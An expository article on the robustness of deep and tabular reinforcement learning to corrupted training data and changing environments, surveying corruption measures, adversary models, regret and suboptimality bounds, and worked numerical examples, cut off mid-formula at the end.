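# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning to corrupted data and non-stationarity: what is proved and what happens in practice

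## What do corrupted data and non-stationarity mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. People use it to control robots, play games and tune large language models towards answers that human raters prefer. In most of these uses the agent is a neural network, and the field is then called deep reinforcement learning.

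An agent can learn only from its data, which record what it saw, what it did and what happened as a result. These data can mislead it if they are corrupted, meaning that someone or something has altered them. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recommendation systems that a few fake clicks can fool. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of annotators who assign high rewards to harmful answers, by mistake or on purpose. Unaltered data can also mislead the agent if the world has changed since it collected them, which is called non-stationarity. Theorists have proved limits on how much harm either can do in small problems, and in larger ones with a linear structure. Those proofs mostly do not cover neural networks, so what is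 known about deep agents still comes largely from experiments.

### States, actions and Bellman targets

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away gets the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Many theoretical papers drop the discount and divide experience into episodes of a fixed length H instead.

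The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected total of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value of a state, V(s), is the same total when the policy picks the first action too. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy, Q*, could simply take the highest-scoring action everywhere, so many algorithms try to learn it. They rely on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

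Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The agent cannot compute this average because it does not know the transition probabilities, so it uses samples instead. For each recorded step, it uses its current Q estimates to compute the Bellman target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and moves Q(s, a) towards it.

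*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains why this works when the data are clean. The right-hand side of the equation, treated as an operation on Q-functions, is a contraction, which means that after it is applied to two different Q-functions, the largest gap between them is at most γ times as large as before. After k rounds, the initial error is at most γᵏ times its original size. But every round uses the recorded rewards and next states, so if those are wrong, the procedure converges just as reliably to wrong values.

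### One false next state in ten

A small example shows how far the effect of a wrong record can spread. In a chain of three states, the agent always moves from A to B and from B to C, where the episode ends. Every reward in the chain is 0, so all three states have a true value of 0. Another state in the environment, G, has a value of 10. Suppose that 10% of the recorded transitions out of B falsely show the agent arriving in G instead of C, and that γ is 0.9.

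The average next state after B now appears to be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Discounted by one step, that gives B a value of 0.9, all of it error. The records of A all correctly show the agent going to B, but the Bellman target for A uses the estimated value of B, so A gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a longer chain, the error would continue backwards, shrinking to 0.73, then 0.66, and would still be about 0.31 ten steps before B.

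Errors like this matter when they change a decision. If the agent can also exit at A for an immediate reward of 0.5, it should, because walking on brings no reward. But an agent trained on the false records values walking on at 0.81, so it walks on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this backward spread to bootstrapping, the practice of training one value estimate on another. The discount makes a single error fade with distance, but many errors can add up. Suppose that at every state along a very long chain, 10% of the records falsely lead to G and the other 90% lead to the next state. Far from the end, the estimated value V then satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × V), so V is about 4.7, more than five times the error at B.

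### How the agent gets its data and what it does with them

In online RL the agent learns while acting. It runs a policy for an episode, updates its estimates and runs a new policy, so it has to spend some time exploring actions that may turn out badly. False data distort the agent's estimates and also affect its choice of what to try next. But an online agent can retry an action when it is unsure of the result.

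Offline RL removes that possibility. The agent must find a good policy from a fixed dataset collected by some other policy (the behaviour policy), without acting at all. Chi and colleagues describe two difficulties this causes even when the data are clean: the behaviour policy may have visited different situations from those a good policy would meet, and some state–action pairs may hardly appear. Coverage is how well a dataset includes what a good policy would visit.

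How the agent represents its estimates also matters. In tabular RL, there are few enough states and actions to store a separate number for each state-action pair. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a linear MDP as one where each pair has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent then needs to learn only d weights for its Q-function at each step of the episode, even if there are millions of states. A table is the special case with one feature per pair. In deep RL, a neural network computes the Q-function, the policy or both, and has to learn useful features.

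The chain example stored its estimates in a table, so the error could spread only along recorded transitions. When estimates share features or network weights, an update at B also changes the estimates for states that resemble B, so the error can spread to those states even if no recorded transitions link them to B.

### What corruption can alter, and how to measure it

A record in an RL dataset contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state, (s, a, r, s′), and any of them may be wrong. Yang and colleagues corrupt each in turn, and also call the next state the "dynamics". Each record has its own copy of the next state, so an attacker can change s′ without changing s in the following record. A dataset of whole trajectories stores each state only once, so *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) considers three independent elements, namely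 states, actions and rewards. Theories of online RL mostly let the adversary change only the reward and the next state.

The simplest measure is the corruption rate ε, the fraction of the data that someone has altered. In the online definition from *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, an agent learns for K episodes and the adversary may interfere in at most εK of them, where it may substitute any reward and any next state. In the offline version, the adversary may replace up to εN of N records with arbitrary data. Some papers instead count the corrupted episodes. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), C is this count, and the agent does not know it. A fixed C becomes negligible as data accumulate, whereas a fixed ε means that bad episodes keep arriving in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks often follow the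 second pattern in practice.

The rate ignores how large the alterations are, but the cumulative corruption ζ measures their size. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines ζ as the sum, over all recorded state-action pairs, of the absolute difference between the expected Bellman target in the clean environment and in the corrupted one. The paper uses this sum instead of a count of altered entries because its adversary interferes during data collection. One false next state then changes which data the collector gathers afterwards, and nobody can tell which of the later differences were part of the attack.

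In the chain, ζ depends on how much G is worth, but ε does not. If the dataset holds 100 transitions out of A and 100 out of B, and ten of these 200 are false, then ε is 5%. Each false record raises its target by 0.9 × 10 = 9, so ζ is 90. If G were worth 1 instead of 10, ε would still be 5% but ζ would fall to 9. For returns between 0 and 1, Ye and colleagues give the rough conversion ε = ζ/(nH), where n is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each.

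Unfortunately, papers do not agree on what to add up:

- Yang and colleagues include corrupted states and actions in ζ. They add a logarithmic term for how far the frequencies of actions in the corrupted data depart from those of the behaviour policy.
- Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, study agents that learn the transition probabilities themselves, and measure the largest relative change in the probability of any next state.
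- Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, take the largest gap in Bellman targets over all states and actions in each round, whether or not the agent went there. They then total these gaps in two ways, as a plain sum and as the square root of T times the sum of squares, where T is the number of rounds.

The way corruption is totaled can change a result by a lot. Suppose an adversary corrupts 10,000 rounds by 0.01 each, for a plain sum of 100. The squared measure is also 100. If the adversary instead corrupts only 100 of those rounds, by 1 each, the plain sum is still 100 but the squared measure is 1,000. Two theorems that both bound the harm as "proportional to the corruption" may therefore give quite different guarantees.

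### What the adversary knows and when it moves

Theorists model corruption as the work of an adversary, even when the real cause would be a broken sensor, because a guarantee against the worst possible alteration also covers accidental ones of the same size. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* assumes an adversary that knows the environment, the learning algorithm and the whole history. At each step, the adversary sees the agent's state and action and the true reward and next state before deciding whether to replace them. In the offline setting, the corresponding adversary inspects the complete dataset before choosing which records to change.

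Much earlier work assumed an adversary that commits to its choices at the start of each episode. This weakens the adversary, because it can't fully predict what an agent will do if the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why it matters whether the adversary sees the agent's action before corrupting the reward. They use a simpler setting, the bandit, which is an RL problem with a single state. A common way to estimate the reward of each action is to divide the observed reward by the probability of the action taken. If the agent takes some action only 1% of the time, the reward it sees there is multiplied by 100. A weak adversary must choose how to alter the reward of every action before the agent draws one. The factor of 100 then does no harm on average, because it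 applies in only one round in 100. A strong adversary chooses after seeing the action, so it can save its corruption budget until the agent takes the rare action, when each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that when the adversary chooses its corruption determines how that corruption should be measured. Facing a strong adversary is equivalent to counting only the alteration for the action taken, while facing a weak one is equivalent to counting the largest alteration planned for any action in each round. Wei and colleagues therefore work with weak corruption, since their adversary decides from past rounds only and they take the maximum over all states and actions. Ye and colleagues work with strong corruption, since their adversary sees the state and action and they measure the corruption there. The same attack is never larger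 on the strong measure than on the weak one, so a bound of the same form is a stronger guarantee if it uses the strong measure.

Di and Gu give the agent the total corruption budget in advance, while Wei and colleagues study the harder and more realistic case in which the agent doesn't have it.

All of this concerns corruption at training time, where the agent must use bad data to learn a policy that does well in the clean environment. In a test-time attack, the training data are clean and the attacker interferes with the trained agent as it acts. Distributionally robust RL also starts from clean training data, but guards against differences between the training and deployment environments.

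### Drift and sudden change

When data is corrupted, there is still one true environment to recover. Under non-stationarity, the environment changes, so old data may be out of date even if it was accurate when collected.

The usual way to limit gradual drift is a variation budget, Δ, a cap on the total change over the learning period. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

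Bᵣ = Σₜ max |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

Bₚ = Σₜ max ‖pₜ₊₁(· | s, a) − pₜ(· | s, a)‖₁

The maximum is over all state–action pairs, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities. The idea comes from work on bandits. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) illustrates its flexibility with a budget of 3 that can be spread over the whole period or used up in the first third. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes the measure's main advantage as covering both slow and abrupt change.

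In a piecewise-stationary environment, conditions stay fixed between abrupt changes, and the agent does not know when those changes will happen. The natural measure of non-stationarity is then the number of changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use both the total amount of change, Δ, and the number of changes plus one, L. If a reward rises by 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, Δ = 1 and L = 1,001, whereas a single jump of 1 gives Δ = 1 and L = 2.

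One can treat corruption as change, since a corrupted episode is equivalent to the environment changing for that episode and then changing back. Wei and Luo use this to convert L′ corrupted episodes into at most 2L′ changes. Converting changes into corrupted episodes can give a much larger number. If the environment changes once and permanently halfway through training, L is only 2, but half of all episodes count as corrupted if we take the original environment as the true one.

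### Four sources of change

The environment itself may change, as when prices move or a robot's joints wear out. Cheung and colleagues assume that such changes happen regardless of what the agent does. The scheme in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also includes changes that the agent's own behaviour causes.

Other agents are another source of non-stationarity. A self-driving car surrounded by other learning cars faces different traffic each week, even though the roads and the laws of motion stay the same. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns of an endless cycle of agents adapting to one another. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a change in a teammate's policy can make the effective transition probabilities non-stationary from the point of view of any one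 agent.

The behaviour policy can also shift during data collection. Some standard offline datasets are logs of another agent's training, so the early records come from a barely trained policy and the late ones from a competent one. The mix of states and actions therefore changes even though the environment does not. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) includes changes of demonstrator, data collector and logging policy in this category, and notes that they affect how much an agent should trust its accumulated evidence.

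Finally, a deep agent's own learning causes non-stationarity, even in a fixed environment. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes three sources. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states. The true value function that the network estimates also changes with the policy. Third, the Bellman targets contain the network's own estimates, so they drift during training even if the policy stays the same. Deep Q-learning, the standard method for training a network to be a Q-function, slows this drift by computing the targets from an older copy of the network, but the targets still change when that copy is updated. Networks that train on shifting data can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

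A variation budget measures only changes in rewards and transitions. These can include changes caused by other agents, if those agents are treated as part of the environment. The budget does not count changes that come from a shifting behaviour policy or from the learner's own updates, so a network's regression problem may keep changing even when Δ is exactly 0.

### Keeping score

The standard measure of an online agent's performance is regret, which is the gap between the value of the best fixed policy and the value of the policy the agent used, summed over K episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap per episode falls towards zero. When the data are corrupted, Wei and colleagues compute regret with the clean rewards and transitions, so an agent gets no credit for rewards that an adversary made up.

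The best fixed policy may be a poor standard for judging an agent in a changing environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 for 500 rounds, and then the rewards swap for another 500. Any policy that sticks to one action collects 500 in total. An agent that always takes the first action therefore has zero regret against the best fixed policy, although it collects nothing in the second half. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy at each moment. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this standard as a sequence of optimal policies, one for each version of the environment. That sequence collects 1,000 here, so the same agent has a dynamic regret of 500.

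When there are no episodes, the benchmark must be chosen carefully, because the best policy for the current transitions may leave the agent stuck in a state that is bad after the transitions change. Cheung and colleagues compare the agent's reward at each step with the best long-run average reward it could earn if the environment stopped changing at that step. They prove that no policy can beat this benchmark by more than an amount that grows with the square root of the product of the variation budget and the number of steps.

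An offline algorithm is judged by the final policy it produces. That policy's suboptimality is the value of the best policy minus its own value, both in the clean environment. In the chain with the exit at A, the agent misled by the false records has a suboptimality of 0.5, and rerunning the same algorithm on the same data will not reduce it. An online agent starting from those records would also lose 0.5 in every episode in which it walked on. But each walk would add a new transition out of B, and if the new transitions were clean, the ten false records would make up a shrinking share of the data. After about 60 such episodes, the agent's estimate for walking would drop below 0.5 and it would take the exit, with a total regret of a little over 30.

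## How much corruption can a tabular or linear agent provably survive while it explores?

Most online algorithms with proven guarantees choose which actions to try by optimism. The agent keeps an upper limit on the value of each action, which is its current estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as data come in. It then takes the action with the highest limit. If the action is good, the agent earns reward. If it is bad, the new data pull the limit down. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* gives the bonus of a standard tabular algorithm, UCBVI, as roughly

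H · √(ln(SAHT/δ) / N)

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, δ is the failure probability the user accepts, and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state.

### How a few false rewards defeat optimism

The formula assumes uncorrupted samples, but corrupted ones shrink the bonus just as fast. Suppose there is one state and each episode lasts one step. Going left always gives a reward of 0.9, and going right always gives 0.5. With a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 19. An adversary reports a reward of 0 whenever the agent goes left. After 77 such reports, the upper limit for left is √(19/77), just under 0.5, while the limit for right always stays above 0.5. The agent therefore goes left at most 77 times and loses 0.4 in nearly every episode, almost 400,000 in total.

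An agent that knew the number of corrupted episodes, C, could protect itself with a larger bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C false rewards can shift an average of N samples by at most C/N, so the agent could add C/N to the bonus and keep trying left until the false samples were outweighed by uncorrupted ones. This works well in tabular problems. But the agent rarely knows C, and in linear problems a larger bonus may not help even if the agent does know it.

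Wei and colleagues show this with an example in which each action has a single feature and its reward is that feature times an unknown weight, whose true value is 1. Suppose the agent chooses between features of 1 and −1 for the first 100 rounds, while the adversary generates rewards as if the weight were −1. In every later round, the agent chooses between 0.01 and −0.01, and the rewards are uncorrupted. Least squares weights each sample by the square of its feature, so a later round counts for 1/10,000 of an early one, and the estimated weight stays negative for a million rounds. Until then the agent picks −0.01 and loses 0.02 per round, about 20,000 in total. Widening the confidence interval doesn't change its choice, because that raises the upper limits of both actions equally. In general, this type of algorithm can lose on the order of √(CT).

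### Layers that tolerate different amounts of corruption

The main alternative to optimism in bandit problems is action elimination. The agent samples uniformly from a list of active actions and removes an action when its upper limit falls below another action's lower limit. This is easier to protect against corruption, but far too slow when an episode has many steps. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, uniform sampling reaches it about once in a million episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* proves that naive elimination can suffer regret that grows exponentially with the episode length H, and then combines elimination with optimism in an algorithm named SuperVIsed.C.

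The algorithm runs about log T copies of UCBVI, called layers. Layer ℓ learns from each episode with probability about 2^−ℓ. If C is 1,000, layer 10 receives roughly one episode in 1,024, so its data should include about one corrupted episode. A small increase in its bonus is enough to account for that corruption, and the increase does not depend on C. Lower layers learn faster because they get more data, but they also get more corrupted episodes.

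Before each episode, the top layer starts with all actions, removes those that its own data rule out, and passes the rest down as a list of active actions. The layer below does the same with that list, and so on. Each layer then acts optimistically within the list it received. In the example with left and right, false reports may lead layer 1 to rank right above left. Once layer 10 has enough data to show that right is worse, it removes right from the list and layer 1 has to go left. The algorithm rebuilds the lists for every episode, so no removal is permanent.

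Two further difficulties arise when there are many states:

- Layer 10 might never visit the states that layer 1 visits, and would then have no evidence with which to correct it. So each episode begins under layer 1, and at every step there is a small chance that a higher layer takes over for the following steps. The higher layers thus gather data in the places where the lower ones go.
- An optimistic agent stops choosing a bad action without ever establishing that it is bad. Each layer therefore computes a second set of limits from all the data, with a bonus large enough for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, and uses whichever limit is tighter.

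The adversary in this theorem knows the history and the agent's randomised policy when it decides whether to corrupt an episode, but not how the random draws will turn out. It therefore cannot aim at the episodes that will go to layer 10. Leaving out H and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

C√(SAT) + S²AC + SAC²

When at most a constant number of episodes are corrupted, this bound matches the best possible rate for clean data in its dependence on S, A and T. But C multiplies √T, because the layer that can correct the others gets data from only about one episode in C. A layer with corrupted estimates can therefore repeat a mistake about C times for each piece of evidence against it. For linear MDPs, the bound grows as C²√T.

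From here on, let T be the number of episodes, and let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and 1. Regret then cannot exceed T, so any bound above T is trivial. Zhang and colleagues point out in their policy gradient paper that the tabular bound becomes trivial when C reaches about √T, and the linear bound when C reaches about T^¼. For a million episodes, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 32 corrupted episodes.

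### From multiplied to added corruption

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) proved the first tabular bounds in which corruption adds to the √T term rather than multiplying it. It also replaced the count of corrupted episodes with the total size of the changes to rewards (Cʳ) and to transition probabilities (Cᵖ).

The main algorithm treats each policy as one option and never discards any. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. Within an epoch, it tests policies that have looked worse less often, with the number of tests roughly proportional to one over the square of the estimated gap between the policy and the best one. A good policy that looked bad because of early corruption still gets some tests, so its estimate can recover. The effect of corruption in an early epoch shrinks by a factor of 16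 with each later epoch.

Against an adversary that decides before the agent draws its policy, the regret is of order √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ). If the adversary alters only rewards, this becomes √T + Cʳ. False transitions do more damage because the agent evaluates many policies from the same recorded transitions. An adversary can distort the resulting estimates in one epoch without detection, then force the algorithm to restart repeatedly in the next epoch while it still relies on them.

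If the adversary can see the agent's action before choosing the corruption, random testing no longer protects the agent. Chen and colleagues therefore return to permanent elimination, with confidence intervals wide enough for a total corruption of about √T. The regret is then of order √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)², a bound that is trivial anyway once Cᵖ + Cʳ exceeds √T. Neither algorithm is practical, because the computation grows with the number of policies, and ten states, two actions and ten steps already allow 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

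Wei and colleagues removed the square. They start from algorithms that take C as an input, such as UCBVI with the larger bonus, and run several copies, each with twice the previous copy's guess of C. In each round they pick a copy at random, and a copy with twice the guess runs about half as often. All copies therefore need to allow for about the same amount of corruption in the rounds they play. If a copy with a low guess earns clearly less reward than one with a higher guess, the low guess must be wrong, and the algorithm drops it. The lowest guess is about √T, since smaller amounts of corruption would not change the order of the bound.

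For tabular problems, an algorithm can achieve regret of order √T + C without knowing C, which matches a known lower bound. When one policy beats all others by a gap Δ, a refined version of this bound replaces √T with 1/Δ if that is smaller. For linear MDPs, a computationally efficient algorithm has a regret bound of order √((1 + C)T), while another has a bound of order √T + C but is too slow to use.

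Their adversary decides based only on past rounds. This matters because, as Wei and colleagues note, a C² term is unavoidable in linear bandits if the adversary sees the current action and the agent does not know C.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, let the adversary see the action but give the agent the cumulative corruption ζ in advance. Their agent may use any class of Q-functions with a low eluder dimension. To find this number, one builds the longest possible sequence of state–action pairs in which each pair is a surprise. That is, two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still disagree on the next one. For linear functions, the eluder dimension is proportional to the number of features. The agent fits its Q-function with uncertainty weighting, which gives less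 influence to samples unlike the rest of its data, and adds a bonus for optimism. Its regret is of order

√(TH · dim · ln N) + ζ · dim

where dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps and N now measures the size of the function class. The general-function bound of Wei and colleagues can be as large as √(Tζ) in the worst case, though it applies to a broader set of problems.

The following table compares these results for a million episodes. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and dependence on problem size, and treats the different measures of corruption as one number C.

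| Result | When the adversary decides | Regret | Trivial from about | Regret at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVIsed.C, tabular | Before the agent's random draws | C√T + C² | C = 1,000 | 110,000 |
| SuperVIsed.C, linear MDP | Before the agent's random draws | C²√T | C = 32 | Trivial |
| Chen and colleagues, tabular | Before or after seeing the action | √T + C² | C = 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, linear MDP, efficient | Before the agent acts | √((1 + C)T) | C = 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
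| Wei and colleagues, tabular | Before the agent acts | √T + C | C = 1,000,000 | 1,100 |
| Ye and colleagues, low eluder dimension, known ζ | After seeing the action | √T + C | C = 1,000,000 | 1,100 |

The last rows look better than they are because of the omitted factors. In the tabular bound of Wei and colleagues, C is multiplied by SA and a power of H. With 50 states and 4 actions, SA is 200, so the bound is trivial once C exceeds T/200, or 0.5% of the maximum, even before counting H.

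Better algorithms cannot remove all such factors either. In their 2024 paper on agents that learn the transition probabilities, Ye and colleagues prove that corruption can force regret of order HdC on any algorithm for linear MDPs, where d is the number of features. The regret bound for their own algorithm has a matching corruption term, which is added to the √T term. The bound assumes that the rewards are known and that no candidate model differs from the true transition probabilities by more than a fixed ratio. The adversary acts after seeing the state and action, but can send the agent only to states the agent could have reached anyway.

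### Why unlimited data do not help against a fixed share of corruption

If an adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of all episodes, C grows in proportion to T. The additive bounds then allow an average loss per episode proportional to ε, which does not shrink as T grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which it fails, with probability at least 1/4, to find a policy within ε/(2(1−γ)) of the best.

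The proof uses two problems that differ only in the effect of one action. Both have a start state and two final states, Good and Bad, in which the agent stays forever. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in Good and 0 in Bad. At the start, it chooses between a safe action, which leads to Good or Bad with equal probability, and a doubtful one, which leads to Good with probability (1−ε)/2 in problem 1 and (1+ε)/2 in problem 2. The safe action is therefore better in problem 1, and the doubtful one is better in problem 2.

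With ε = 0.1, the doubtful action reaches Good 45% of the time in problem 1 and 55% of the time in problem 2. With γ = 0.9, being in Good is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. A wrong choice changes the chance of reaching Good by 0.05, which costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and this is ε/(2(1−γ)). (The theorem values Good on arrival. Discounted back to the start state, the loss is 0.45.)

In problem 1, the adversary can make the doubtful action look as it would in problem 2. Suppose a uniformly random number U between 0 and 1 determines where the action leads. The agent reaches Good if U is at most 0.45 in problem 1, or at most 0.55 in problem 2. The outcomes differ only when U falls between these numbers, which happens in one episode in ten. If the adversary reports Good instead of Bad in only those episodes, the agent's data follow the same distribution as uncorrupted data from problem 2.

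The adversary may corrupt at most εK of K episodes, and chance may occasionally require more. But even if the agent always takes the doubtful action, the required number averages εK and stays within the limit with a probability of at least about 1/2. Now consider how often the agent would settle on the doubtful action if its data came from problem 2:

- If it does so less than 3/4 of the time, it fails in problem 2 more than 1/4 of the time, without any corruption at all.
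- If it does so at least 3/4 of the time, it fails in problem 1 at least 1/4 of the time, because the adversary runs out of budget in at most half of all cases and 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

Collecting more episodes does not help the agent, because the adversary's budget grows at the same rate. Knowing ε does not help either. The adversary benefits from seeing the true outcome before acting. If it had to overwrite outcomes without seeing them, it would waste some of its corruptions on episodes that were going to reach Good anyway, and would have to corrupt about 18% of the doubtful choices instead of 10%.

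For rewards in a known range, the additive bound of Ye and colleagues also gives an average loss proportional to ε, which is the right dependence, but the factors multiplying ε are larger. The policy-gradient methods of Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a loss of order √ε, or ε^¼ when false rewards can be arbitrarily large.

### Q-learning when a false reward can have any size

A bound on total corruption rules out the crudest attack, reporting a reward of a billion. An agent that knows the range of possible rewards can clip such a reward. But the range of uncorrupted rewards is sometimes unknown, and then a huge reward might be real.

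Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study this case for Q-learning, which moves Q(s, a) a small step towards the Bellman target after each observation. "Asynchronous" means that the data arrive as one stream and each observation updates only the state–action pair the agent has just visited. The theorem assumes that the agent already explores enough, because a fixed behaviour policy takes every action with positive probability in every state. It bounds the largest error in the final Q-table rather than regret.

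At each step, with probability ε, an adversary replaces the true reward with a false one of any size. It can base the false reward on the whole history but cannot choose which steps to corrupt, so in this respect it is weaker than the adversary of Zhang and colleagues. The true rewards need only have a finite mean and variance.

A single reward of a billion would make plain Q-learning fail. The robust version keeps all past rewards for each state-action pair and estimates their mean by trimming. It sets a lower and an upper cutoff from half of the rewards, clips the other half to those cutoffs, and averages the clipped half. This estimate can still occasionally be far off, so the algorithm also rejects estimates outside a plausible region, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the user cannot supply bounds on the mean and variance of the rewards, the algorithm uses a slowly growing function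 of time instead.

After T steps, the error is of order 1/√T + √ε, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. The first term is the usual rate for clean data. When the samples come from a single trajectory, the first term grows with the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order √ε is unavoidable. This is worse than the ε in the bound of Zhang and colleagues because honest rewards may include rare large values. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, while another gives 10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about 1. An adversary who controls 1% of the rewards can make the first action look exactly like the second, shifting its apparent mean by 0.1, or √0.01. Corruption therefore soon matters more than a shortage of data. After a million steps, 1/√T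 is 0.001, but √ε is 0.01 even if only one reward in 10,000 is false.

The upper and lower bounds still did not match for rarely visited pairs. The √ε term in the upper bound grows as the least-visited pair is visited less often, whereas the lower bound does not depend on visits. It was unclear whether this gap arose because rare visits make corruption more harmful or because of the algorithm. Maity and Mitra showed in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (July 2026) that the algorithm was the cause.

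The new method updates the Q-table only at the end of each long batch of steps. During a batch, the agent collects, for each state–action pair, the observed rewards and the current value estimates of the observed next states. At the end, it computes a robust average of each list and combines the two averages into one estimate of the Bellman target. The agent visits even rare pairs many times in a long batch, so these averages vary much less than the single-sample updates of the earlier algorithm. Each update shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, so about log T updates are enough.

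When only the rewards are corrupted, the corruption term now matches the lower bound and no longer grows when some state-action pairs are rarely visited. The clean-data term also depends less strongly on the rarest pair than it does in a standard analysis of ordinary Q-learning.

Batching also lets the agent handle false next states, which the earlier theorem did not allow. A false next state affects the target only through its estimated value, and the range of those estimates is known. The agent can therefore clip to that range, which limits the error in the average to order ε times the range, instead of √ε. Clipping would not fix the chain in the previous section, where 10% of the records at B falsely led to G. The value of G was a legitimate 10, so clipping would not change it, and B would still come out 0.9 too high. The theorem does guarantee that such errors cannot build up without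 limit as the agent trains one estimate on another.

These guarantees apply only to tabular agents. Maity and Mitra assume that the behaviour policy can get from any state to any other. They prove the result for states drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution, though they expect the proof to extend to a single trajectory. The user must supply the corruption rates for rewards and next states, and the trimming step requires that no more than about 8% of the rewards are false.

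## What can be proved about learning from a corrupted fixed dataset?

Unlike an online agent, an offline agent cannot retry an action to check a suspicious record. If only three records show an action and all three report a high reward, the agent cannot find out whether those rewards were real. An adversary can exploit this by altering the records of actions that rarely appear.

### Coverage and pessimism

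Even in clean data, an agent can overestimate the reward of actions that appear only rarely. Suppose 100 actions each give a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and each appears in only four records. By chance, about six of them will have given 1 all four times. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will pick one of these and expect twice the reward it will get on average.

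*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) deals with this by flipping the sign of the bonus that online agents use for exploration. In this approach, called pessimism, the agent subtracts a penalty from each estimate, larger where data are scarce, and picks the action with the highest resulting estimate. Pessimistic value iteration does this at every step of the episode, working backwards from the last.

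If the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the estimated Bellman target, the agent never overestimates the value of its own policy. It can fall short of a better policy only by underestimating that policy's value, and the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the better policy's path. The dataset therefore needs to cover only the states and actions that one good policy would visit (single-policy coverage).

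In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues measure this with a number κ. When the states and actions can be listed in a table, κ is the largest ratio of how often the good policy visits a state–action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy spends 10% of its steps on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, κ is at least 5.

Full coverage is a stronger condition that requires the data to cover every state-action pair or, in a linear MDP, every direction of the feature space. It is measured by ξ, which in the tabular case is the smallest fraction of the data that falls on any one pair. In a linear MDP, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the data, which measures how much data lies in the worst-covered direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the dimension of the feature space.

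### Why the harm grows with the number of features

With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 200 state–action pairs, so at least one of them makes up no more than 0.5% of the data. An adversary who may alter 0.1% of all records can therefore alter a fifth of that pair's records.

Suppose this rare pair appears to pay 0.2 on average, while another pair pays 0.1. Either the records are true, or the rare pair pays nothing and the adversary made up the rest. The data look the same in both cases, and an agent that guesses wrong loses 0.1 at every step it spends there. Zhang and colleagues place such pairs at the end of a tree of states, where the agent stays for the rest of the episode. They prove that every algorithm has some problem on which corruption costs it an amount of order

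dHε

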